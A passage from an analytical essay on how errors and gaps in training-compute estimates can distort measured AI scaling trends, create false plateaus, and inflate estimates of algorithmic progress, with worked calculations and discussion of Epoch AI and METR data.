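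A critic argued that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When the author removed both, the weighted mean was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the mean was still large for two models. The author also tested each threshold by removing one model at a time and finding the new set of record lows. The result ranged from 1.2× to 10 million× a year at a score of 10, where three models set the trend, and from 8× to 33× at a score of 20, where eight did.

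Leaving out closed models that lack good compute estimates can also bias the slope. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute. With a reliable estimate for o1, Grok 3 might not have counted as a low-compute record, and the slope would have been less steep. The author considered estimating compute for such models but decided against it to limit the project's scope. The critic expected the missing models to make progress look slower overall. The bias could go in either direction, because omitting an efficient model makes the slope too steep if the model came early and too shallow if it came late.

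The critic also objected that newer models may have trained on material resembling the benchmarks, and that reasoning models get higher scores by using extra computation when answering. The author agreed that contamination was an important limitation, but counted reasoning training as a form of algorithmic progress, like the move to the Transformer. In the author's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B used about one-eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which was 7.5 months older, and scored higher. Both models are well documented, so errors in the compute figures are unlikely to explain the gap. But the newer model produced about seven times as much text when taking the tests.

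The author responded to the charge that such scattered results made the method unreliable by saying that the results did not justify confidence in any particular number, but were still evidence of progress well above the 3× a year estimated in earlier work on pre-training. The author's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. For the year to September 2026, the author predicted that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 20-fold, while the critic predicted that it would fall about 13-fold. Both predictions were much lower than the 60× in the title.

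## How a steady trend can look like a plateau

Regression dilution makes a trend less steep, but on its own it does not make the trend level off. In the example with Likely errors, a slope of 10 points per order of magnitude shrinks to 6.7, but the fitted line is still straight. A steady trend looks like a plateau only if something distorts the data for the newest or largest models more than the rest.

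Different data problems can make a steady trend look like a plateau, depending on the graph. On a graph of capability against compute, random errors in compute can imitate the diminishing returns that analysts look for. On a graph of compute against date, the same errors move points up or down and only add scatter, so a false plateau is more likely to come from missing compute estimates for large models.

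### Errors that grow over time

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability index at every scale. The early models in a dataset range evenly from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP and have Confident records, while the later ones range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP and have Speculative records. Separate fits give 8.9 points per order of magnitude for the early models and 4.7 for the later ones (own calculation). Returns to compute seem to have almost halved, although the true slope never changed.

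Records for the leading developers have probably become less certain. On Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, most of the 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have only speculative estimates, unlike most of their earlier models. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope was less than half as steep for larger models as for smaller ones, and growing error could explain some of that drop. But the drop is larger than the one in the example, which already assumes an extreme change in record quality, so growing error probably doesn't explain all of it unless the larger models also cover a narrower range of compute.

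Unlike a real slowdown, growing error leaves a gap between the lines fitted to the earlier and later groups. If the errors average zero, each group's average compute and average score still lie on the true line. In the example, the two averages are 3 OOM and 30 points apart, which gives the correct slope of 10 points per OOM. But at 10²³ FLOP, the later fitted line starts about 9.5 points above the end of the earlier one. If returns had really fallen to 4.7 points per OOM at 10²³ FLOP, the lines would meet there and the averages would be only 22 points apart (own calculation). A standard broken-line fit hides the gap because it forces the two lines to join.

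### The top of the compute range

Errors of constant size can also bend a straight trend, because overestimated models collect at the top of the recorded range.

For normally distributed errors, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives the size of the effect. Let w be the logarithm of recorded compute, s the standard deviation of the error, and f the density of recorded values, meaning how common models are at each value of w. The average true value among models recorded at w is

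w + s² (ln f)′

where (ln f)′ is the slope of ln f at w. If models become rarer as w rises, this slope is negative and the average true value is lower than the recorded one. There are more models just below w that an overestimate could lift to w than models just above it that an underestimate could lower.

Capability rises by k for each unit of true compute. The slope on recorded compute is therefore k times the rate at which the average true value rises with w:

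k × (1 + s² (ln f)″)

Here (ln f)″ is the rate at which the slope of ln f changes. Where models are evenly spread, ln f is flat and the fitted slope is correct. If the number of models falls by the same factor with each order of magnitude, ln f slopes down in a straight line. Recorded values are then all too high by the same amount on average, which shifts the trend without flattening it. If the recorded values follow a normal distribution, (ln f)″ is the same everywhere and the factor in brackets equals the reliability ratio. One part of the graph flattens more than the others only if models abruptly become rare.

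A sharp upper limit on true compute is the extreme case. Suppose true compute is evenly spread up to a limit L, and no model exceeds it. The density of recorded values is then proportional to

Φ((L − w) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the limit, Φ equals ½, its slope is 1 ÷ √(2π) and its second derivative is zero. This makes (ln f)″ equal to −(2 ÷ π) ÷ s². The error variance cancels, and the factor is

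1 − 2 ÷ π ≈ 0.36

whatever the size of the errors (own calculation). Larger errors widen the flattened region instead. The next table shows it for Likely errors, a true slope of 10 and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP (own calculation).

| Recorded compute (FLOP) | Local slope, points per OOM | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴·⁵ | 9.5 | 1.03× |
| 10²⁵ | 8.1 | 1.2× |
| 10²⁵·⁵ | 5.8 | 1.7× |
| 10²⁶ | 3.6 | 3× |
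| 10²⁶·⁵ | 2.2 | 7× |
| 10²⁷ | 1.4 | 18× |

Separate lines fitted to the models recorded between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP and to those above 10²⁵ have slopes of 9.8 and 4.4, respectively (own calculation). An analyst comparing the two would conclude that returns to compute had more than halved at the frontier.

Real data are unlikely to end so sharply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes a heavy-tailed distribution, with many small models and progressively fewer large ones. This gradual decline flattens the top much less than a sharp cutoff would. The same report gives a historical median of only three notable models a year that used more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute. With so few points, an analyst can't measure the curvature of ln f well enough to calculate a reliable correction, and one or two bad estimates can bend the end of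 the trend.

Errors in release dates flatten a trend near the end of the series, because the data stop at the present. If releases are evenly spread over time and the recorded dates have errors with a standard deviation of three months, the slope measured against recorded date is only 36% of the true slope at the end of the series, compared with 89% six months earlier (own calculation). A flat stretch that covers only the last few months is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

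### Missing compute estimates

If nobody can estimate the compute of the largest models, recorded compute can level off while true compute keeps growing. Suppose the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and, from some date on, estimates exist only for models with at most a tenth of the largest model's compute. The recorded maximum then stays flat for 17 months, the time it takes compute to grow tenfold at that rate, before resuming its old growth rate. If the missing estimates affect only the last year of a four-year series, a line fitted to the largest recorded models shows growth of 2.6× a year instead of 5× (own calculation).

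Choosing the top five models by compute does not prevent this, because smaller models with estimates take the places of the missing ones.

Coverage has not worsened overall. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure. Since 2010, the number of models with a figure has grown by 18% a year and the total number by 12%. But the trend estimate depends on whether the largest models have compute figures. The table gives the available estimates for some leading models from 2025.

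| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (benchmark scores) or 2.7 × 10²⁶ (hardware) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10²⁶ |

The GPT-5 figure comes from a remark by Ho and colleagues that the model used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. The hardware figure for GPT-4.5, calculated earlier, uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Most of the other 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Epoch AI thinks used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute have no specific estimate.

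The record for 2026 is even thinner. In late September, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists these models first and second on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the summary was up to date, neither had a compute estimate above Grok 4's. The two models may have used less compute than Grok 4, or nobody may have been able to estimate how much they used. The summary may also have been out of date, since it counts about 3,200 models while Epoch AI's documentation counts 3,731.

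Taken at face value, the recorded maximum did not move for 14 months, a period in which fivefold annual growth would have raised it to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (own calculation). But records come in jumps even when the trend is steady. In an earlier case, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, came out in December 2023, and the first model in the database above 10²⁶ FLOP came 14 months later.

Capability did not level off over the same period. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Rising scores could reflect large training runs whose compute nobody has estimated,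 or better training methods at constant compute, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at roughly two orders of magnitude, which would have taken GPT-5's pre-training to about 10²⁷ FLOP. The decrease seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

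Epoch AI instead argues that OpenAI trained a smaller model to save time. The post-training methods behind reasoning models gave OpenAI more improvement for each unit of compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data, and OpenAI did not want to wait because competitors were already ahead in coding. It therefore scaled up post-training on the smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

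The published estimates support a decrease in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 less firmly than Epoch AI states it. The estimates are 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 10²⁶ for GPT-5, a gap of 0.43 OOM. The probability that GPT-4.5 used more is nearly nine in ten if GPT-5's figure has errors at the Confident level, and about three in four if it has errors at the Likely level (own calculation, using Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time and 30–50% utilization). Using the benchmark-based figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 would give an increase instead. Epoch AI's argument about OpenAI's incentives and schedule adds evidence that makes a real decrease the better explanation.

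However, the decrease at OpenAI did not extend to the largest training runs. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and used about five times as much compute. Epoch AI points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6× a year. Over the same period, fivefold annual growth in the most compute-intensive models would have produced a 56-fold increase (own calculation). The two trends differ because the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used much more compute than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. A graph of the best models can therefore accurately show a near-plateau while compute in the largest models grows steadily.

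Although GPT-5's training run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's overall spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The unchanged record is consistent with this prediction, since GPT-6 could have used more than GPT-4.5 and still less than Grok 4.

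### How reliably a change of slope can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested how well an analyst could detect a change in the pace of capability gains by simulating models whose capability grew at a steady rate and then suddenly accelerated. The example in their appendix has 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The analyst sees only the scores, uses them to estimate each model's capability, and fits two joined lines to the frontier models, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. If the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set threshold, the analyst reports an acceleration.

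When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise affected this delay the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If an analyst put the chance of a real doubling at 20%, a positive result would raise it to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a doubling (own calculation). Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

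On real data, they found a break in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. METR's time horizons suggest a similar acceleration in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely, although both measures draw on many of the same models.

These simulations are of little use for judging the effect of errors in compute or release dates, because their noise is in capability and benchmark difficulty, and they test accelerations, not slowdowns. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long it would take to detect a slowdown in training compute. Suppose growth falls from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM per year, the earlier trend and the date of the break are known exactly, and ten models come out each year. If compute errors are the only scatter, the change in slope reaches twice its standard error after about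 12 months with Confident records, 18 months with Likely ones and 24 months with Speculative ones (own calculation). These figures are optimistic, because real models also scatter around the trend for other reasons and nobody knows the break date in advance. If growth halved when Grok 4 came out, the change could still be hard to confirm at the end of 2026.

### Checks that separate an artefact from a slowdown

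To test whether errors have flattened the slope of capability on compute, an analyst can refit it using only Confident records. If growing error caused the flattening, the slope at the top of the compute range should become steeper. In the earlier example, it would rise from 4.7 to 8.9 points per OOM. The comparison is fair only if both fits cover the same range of compute, because dropping uncertain records usually narrows the range, which also flattens the slope. The analyst should also leave out compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI advises. If too few Confident records remain at the top of the range, the test can't distinguish error from diminishing returns.

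For missing models, the analyst does the opposite, entering a low and a high guess for each leading model without an estimate and repeating the fit with each set of guesses. If the plateau disappears under the high guesses, the data do not establish one. The high guesses must be physically possible. The 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needed to keep the record on trend would take about 800,000 H100 chips running for four months at 40% utilization (own calculation). According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The 800,000-chip run was feasible by November, though it would have used more than half of the site. It is less certain that any developer had enough chips in time for a September release.

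If the lag between training and release grew by six months during the last year of a series, fivefold annual growth would appear as 2.2× for that year (own calculation). To test whether release delays explain a plateau, an analyst can refit the trend with longer lags for recent models and with announcement dates in place of release dates. A real plateau should remain after both changes, and also after removing the last few months of data, where date errors have the most effect.

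Data on chips, power and spending can be used to check for a slowdown without relying on compute figures for individual models. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, so developers cannot hide a slowdown or continued growth just by keeping model details secret. In late 2026, these indicators were still rising.

| Indicator | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× per year |
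| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× per year |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× per year |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× per year |

The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Publications* and the other figures from Epoch AI's dashboard. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute every year, total compute is growing about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI (own calculation). If the share of compute that goes to training runs stays constant, Anthropic can sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute, and OpenAI slightly slower growth.

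The share of compute that goes to final training runs may not stay constant. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and serving customers also takes a large amount. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its research spending nearly doubled, so strong growth in chips and spending cannot show that final training runs grew. Such growth does rule out a shortage of money or hardware as the explanation for a plateau. If chips, power and spending levelled off together with recorded compute, a real slowdown would be much more likely.

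There is some reason to expect a plateau eventually. The computing power of new chips is growing more slowly than in 2023, when it grew about 6× a year, and training runs that grow fivefold each year take up a rising share of the world's supply. But the leading developers still have room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five leading developers together probably used less than half.

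No published claim of a plateau appears to have gone through all these checks. The closest attempt is tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which examines the claim that pre-training has stopped working. It uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute when algorithms barely change. Using a single family of well-documented models avoids most of the error in the slope. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as predicted by extrapolating this trend from GPT-4.

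But the extrapolation assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's figures for total training compute give a ratio between 3, using benchmark scores, and 13, using the midpoints of the hardware ranges. The expected gain on GPQA Diamond would then be between 6 and 13 percentage points, using the slope Denain found of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute (own calculation). A smaller true ratio would strengthen tmychow's conclusion. A much larger one could reverse it, and a larger ratio remains possible because GPT-4's record is Speculative.

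## Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Analysts regress capability on both compute and date to estimate how much progress would remain if growth in training compute slowed. Random errors in the compute data make compute look less important than it is and algorithmic progress look faster than it is.

Researchers attribute to algorithms any progress that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain and that economists attribute to productivity. If compute is badly measured, some of its effect is wrongly attributed to algorithms.

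### Conditional reliability

Compute has grown as algorithms have improved, so a least-squares fit of capability on compute and release date has to rely on differences between models released at about the same time. Its compute coefficient is the same as the one obtained by subtracting from each model's compute the amount its release date predicts, then fitting capability to the remainder.

The subtraction removes much of the true variation in compute but none of the random error, which has nothing to do with dates. The reliability ratio that matters is therefore the one for compute after its dependence on date has gone. This is the conditional reliability:

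conditional reliability = V ÷ (V + U)

where V is the variance of true compute among models released at the same time and U is the variance of the errors.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for ten years, and compute among models released at the same time has a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM. With errors at the Likely level, the simple reliability ratio is 0.93, so dilution would barely affect a regression on compute alone. The conditional reliability is only 0.63 (own calculation). Another ten years of data would raise the simple ratio but would not change the conditional one.

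A spread of 0.8 OOM in training compute is realistic. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. If compute is lognormally distributed, that is a standard deviation of 0.95 OOM. Allowing for fivefold annual growth over the two and a half years of data lowers it to about 0.8 (own calculation), and part of that is measurement error.

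### How errors turn into algorithmic progress

Let k be the true gain in capability per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, m the true gain per year at fixed compute, g the growth of compute in OOM per year, and λ the conditional reliability. True algorithmic progress is r = m ÷ k.

With classical errors, the fitted compute coefficient approaches λk. But the passing of a year still raises capability by kg + m on average, and the fit has to reproduce that. It credits λkg to compute and gives the rest to the date, so the date coefficient approaches

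m + (1 − λ)kg

Dividing this by λk gives the apparent rate of algorithmic progress, r ÷ λ + g(1 − λ) ÷ λ. Since 1 ÷ λ equals 1 + U ÷ V, this simplifies to

apparent progress = r + (r + g) × U ÷ V

The next table gives an example in which true algorithmic progress is 3× a year, compute grows 5× a year, the spread is 0.8 OOM and the true slope is 10 points per OOM (own calculation).

| Errors in compute | Conditional reliability | Points per OOM of compute | Points per year at fixed compute | Apparent algorithmic progress |
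|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 4.8 | 3× a year |
| Confident | 0.87 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 4.4× a year |
| Likely | 0.63 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 14× a year |
| Speculative | 0.43 | 4.3 | 8.7 | about 100× a year |

The multiples grow so quickly because the bias is in the exponent. At the Likely level, measured progress is 1.16 OOM a year instead of 0.48. Even if algorithms had not improved at all, errors at the Likely level would produce an apparent gain of 2.5× a year (own calculation).

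Restricting the sample to frontier models makes the problem worse because they differ less in compute. With a spread of 0.4 OOM instead of 0.8, Confident errors distort the estimate as much as Likely errors do in the table, and a true rate of 3× a year is again estimated as 14× (own calculation).

The formula assumes classical errors that are unrelated to date. Berkson errors leave both coefficients correct on average if the relation is linear. If records miss a growing share of compute, the missing growth is counted as algorithmic progress. For example, if the records start complete but miss half the compute four years later, true algorithmic progress of 3× a year would be estimated as 3.6× (own calculation).

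### The same bias from hidden differences in algorithms

The formula also follows from a theorem in Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Whitfill examines the selection bias mentioned earlier, which arises because studies often assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time.

The theorem treats the difference in algorithm quality as a hidden term, unrelated to date. Let c be its covariance with the logarithm of the recorded input, and R the variance of the recorded input around its trend. In large samples, the bias in the rate of algorithmic progress is

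−(r + g) × c ÷ (R + c)

Whitfill derives this for the size of the training dataset, but the algebra is the same for compute. To apply it to measurement error, note that true compute is recorded compute minus the error, so the hidden term is −u. Its covariance with recorded compute is −U, and R is V + U. The bias becomes

(r + g) × U ÷ (V + U − U) = (r + g) × U ÷ V

which is the result above. In other words, a model whose compute an analyst has overestimated looks just like a model with poor algorithms.

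Measurement error always makes c negative and so exaggerates algorithmic progress. Real selection can make c positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, which makes c positive and understates algorithmic progress. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms may be able to win with modest resources and see no reason to scale further, which makes c negative. If the best algorithms go into the largest training runs, the biases from selection and measurement error partly cancel.

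To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from a study of language models, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the hidden term had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking their exact sizes seriously.

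### The gap between experiments and historical data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study behind those simulations. They measured capability by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. In their equation, one part of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters grows and another as the dataset grows, and both parts also shrink as the date gets later. From the fitted coefficients, they calculated that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

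Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to growing compute and data and the rest to algorithms. The conference version of their paper has a wider 90% interval than the preprint for the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given performance. The interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 64× to 1.5× a year.

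Whitfill compared the study's exponent on dataset size with experiments that kept the algorithms fixed and varied the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.37 in the experiments but about 0.04 in the historical data. Ten times as much data cuts the data-related part of the loss by 57% with the experimental exponent and by 9% with the historical one (own calculation). Since the rate of progress is the date coefficient divided by this exponent, Whitfill initially concluded that the study may have overstated progress by a factor of about nine, which would make the halving time more than six years. In a later survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the study, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

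The factor of nine is probably far too large, because it corrects the exponent but not the date coefficient. By the theorem, whatever shrank the exponent also inflated the date coefficient. Correcting both would make true progress negative, which is impossible, unless datasets had grown by less than about 13% a year (own calculation). This holds even if the whole 8.4-month estimate came from using data more efficiently. Datasets grew much faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so hidden differences in algorithms cannot explain most of the gap.

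A difference between the equations may explain more of it. The experimental one includes a constant for irreducible loss, which no amount of data or compute can remove. Ho and colleagues (2024) left this constant out of their main model because they could not estimate it well. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the rest of the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.17 when the dataset grows tenfold, as an exponent of 0.37 implies. Total loss then falls from 2.10 to 1.87, and fitting an equation without the constant to those totals would give an exponent of 0.05 (own calculation, with invented figures). Leaving out the constant should also shrink the date coefficient, so it need not change the estimated rate of progress much. Ho and colleagues report that their halving time hardly depends on whether the constant is included.

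Whitfill says their own explanation was the scale of the models in their data. He agrees that the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. Measurement error is unlikely to be a major one, because the study relied on parameter counts and dataset sizes, which research papers usually report, and its models spanned more than eight orders of magnitude of compute.

### Three answers from one dataset

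Compute errors are more likely to have affected the results of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Besides their main estimate of 6× a year, Ho and colleagues (2025) tried other ways of estimating the slope of capability on compute. Two of these used all the models with compute estimates, one leaving out the date and one including it in an ordinary least-squares regression.

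| Source of the slope | Capability units per tenfold compute | Units per year at fixed compute | Algorithmic progress | Total units per year if compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, date left out | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7× a year | 0.56 |
| Within Llama families | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6× a year | 0.57 |
| All models, date included | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20× a year | 0.57 |

The slopes in the table are converted to base-10 logarithms, and the 0.28 follows from the reported 20× and 0.37. The last column is each slope multiplied by 0.7, plus the yearly gain (own calculation).

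Leaving release date out of a regression of performance on compute makes the compute slope too steep, because later models also have better algorithms and the slope includes their effect. Including the date removes that bias but exposes the slope to dilution, in which errors in the compute data pull it toward zero.

Estimating the slope of capability against compute within the Llama families largely avoids both problems, because the models in a family share their algorithms and their compute is well documented. The analysts then subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability and track the remainder over time. Errors in compute carry over into this remainder, but they add only scatter if they average zero.

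This protection disappears if the analyst picks models by the remainder. When Ho and colleagues (2025) followed the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose from 6× to 9× a year. Models with underestimated compute are more likely to seem to have the best algorithms, just as they are more likely to set the record lows in MIRI's catch-up analysis.

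Measurement error would produce a gap about as large as the one between 6× and 20×. If the slope from the Llama families is right, the conditional reliability in the joint regression is 0.28 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.73. With a spread of 0.8 OOM, that implies an error standard deviation of 0.48 OOM, which is between the levels for the Confident and Likely labels (own calculation). A database that mixes these labels could easily have errors of that size.

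But the difference has other possible causes. The regression's interval, 7× to 40×, lies within the 1× to 50× range across the Llama families, and each family has only four models. Used alone, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20× a year, the same as the joint regression, while Llama 2 gives 4×. Ho and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Selection could also produce the pattern if developers with weaker algorithms compensate by using more compute.

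In the survey for Epoch AI, Ho estimated progress at around 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He found such rates hard to explain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it would be almost a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar.

Ho suggested two explanations. One is better training data, including text written by larger models, whose own compute the records leave out. The other is that some innovations save more compute at larger scales. In small experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that appears to come from new ideas could therefore come from using a few earlier innovations at larger scales. Measurement error is a third possible explanation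 when the estimates come from joint regressions.

### Results for larger models

The regressions by Mertens and colleagues, which compare three release periods between late 2022 and early 2025, also combine a shallow compute slope with a large time effect. At fixed compute, the log-odds of a correct answer rose from the first period to the last by 0.26 for major developers' smaller models and by 0.80 for their larger ones. With the compute slopes given earlier (1.10 and 0.47), algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 for small models and 51 for large ones (own calculation).

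This pattern would appear if compute estimates were least accurate for the largest models, but also if algorithms worked better at scale. When Mertens and colleagues let the compute slope vary over time, it was steeper by 0.13 and 0.16 in the two later periods, but the standard errors were larger than these increases. The small-model figure is also very uncertain because the standard error of the time effect is almost twice the estimate.

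An error in one important record can instead exaggerate the role of compute. When the analysis was repeated without the guesses about closed models, DeepSeek-V3 became the top performer. Its training compute was recorded as 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and matches the figure obtained by counting inactive parameters as well as active ones.

They then attributed an improvement of 1.5 in log-odds between Llama 2-70B and DeepSeek-V3 to growth in compute. With the correct figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the actual rise in log-odds (own calculation). The check therefore gives much less support to the conclusion that scale drives progress at the frontier. Random errors across many models flatten the compute slope, but overestimating the last model's compute inflates the contribution attributed to compute,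 because the slope is multiplied by a larger difference in compute.

### Forecasts of a slowdown in compute

A forecast that assumes compute will keep growing at its old rate does not need to divide past progress correctly between compute and algorithms. If the estimate understates the effect of compute, it overstates the effect of the date by the same amount, so the errors cancel as long as the two keep rising together. In the example with a true slope of 10 points per OOM, capability rises by 11.8 points a year, and the coefficients in every row of the table imply that same total. The three Rosetta Stone estimates also agree on a total of 0.56 to 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues (2025) measured directly at the frontier.

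The errors stop cancelling when compute growth changes. If compute growth halves on the logarithmic scale, from 5× to about 2.2× a year, while algorithms improve as before, true progress falls to 8.3 points a year, but the forecast from coefficients fitted to Likely records is 9.5. If compute stops growing, true progress is 4.8 points a year and the forecast is 7.3 (own calculation). In that case, the analyst would expect progress to slow by 38%, when it would actually slow by 59%.

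The same error makes a regulatory threshold seem to go out of date faster than it does. After a year of 3× progress, a capability that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3.3 × 10²⁴, but an analyst using the diluted estimate of 14× would expect it to take 7 × 10²³ (own calculation).

Even a correct date coefficient may not hold if compute growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if developers have enough compute to use them. Gains that looked independent of compute would then stop soon after compute stopped growing. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were scaling up, and that under a lasting compute limit they might find more that suit small ones.

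*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, avoids the joint regression. It forecasts METR's time horizon with a ratio of growth rates:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Both past rates are trends over time, estimated from OpenAI's models and its spending on research and training compute since 2018. Compute is on the vertical axis of such a trend, so random errors in it do not flatten the slope. If OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability is forecast for 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

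Errors that change over time can still bias the forecast, because only constant errors cancel in the ratio. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had to convert dollars into FLOP, using what they call guesswork about the chips, their prices and their utilization. If recorded compute understated growth by 0.075 OOM a year, both before and after a slowdown, a true halving of growth from 5× a year would look like a fall to 44% of the old rate (own calculation), and the forecast delay would be too long.

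The theory behind the ratio is the larger source of uncertainty. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so halving compute growth eventually halves algorithmic progress too. In the example above, where algorithms improved regardless of compute, halving compute growth slowed capability growth by only 30%. The theory also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up algorithmic research without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that allowing for human researchers changes the result only slightly, with horizon growth dropping by about 45% instead of 50%.

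The theory predicts that time horizon rises with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, at the same slope in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Training compute is well documented for both families, and their results roughly fit the prediction, although time horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for the levelling off increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

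They also used the slope from these families to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, again without a joint regression. They divided horizon growth by the slope and subtracted compute growth, so a small error in the slope can noticeably change the estimate. If compute grew fivefold a year and the true slope were 10% steeper, the estimate would fall to about 2.7× (own calculation).

The ratio also requires steady growth in both compute and time horizons. METR's horizons appear to have grown faster from 2024, but recorded training compute shows no matching acceleration. If the change is real, something other than compute growth has driven part of the trend, and slower compute growth might delay progress less than the forecast implies.

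## Corrections that start from a known error size

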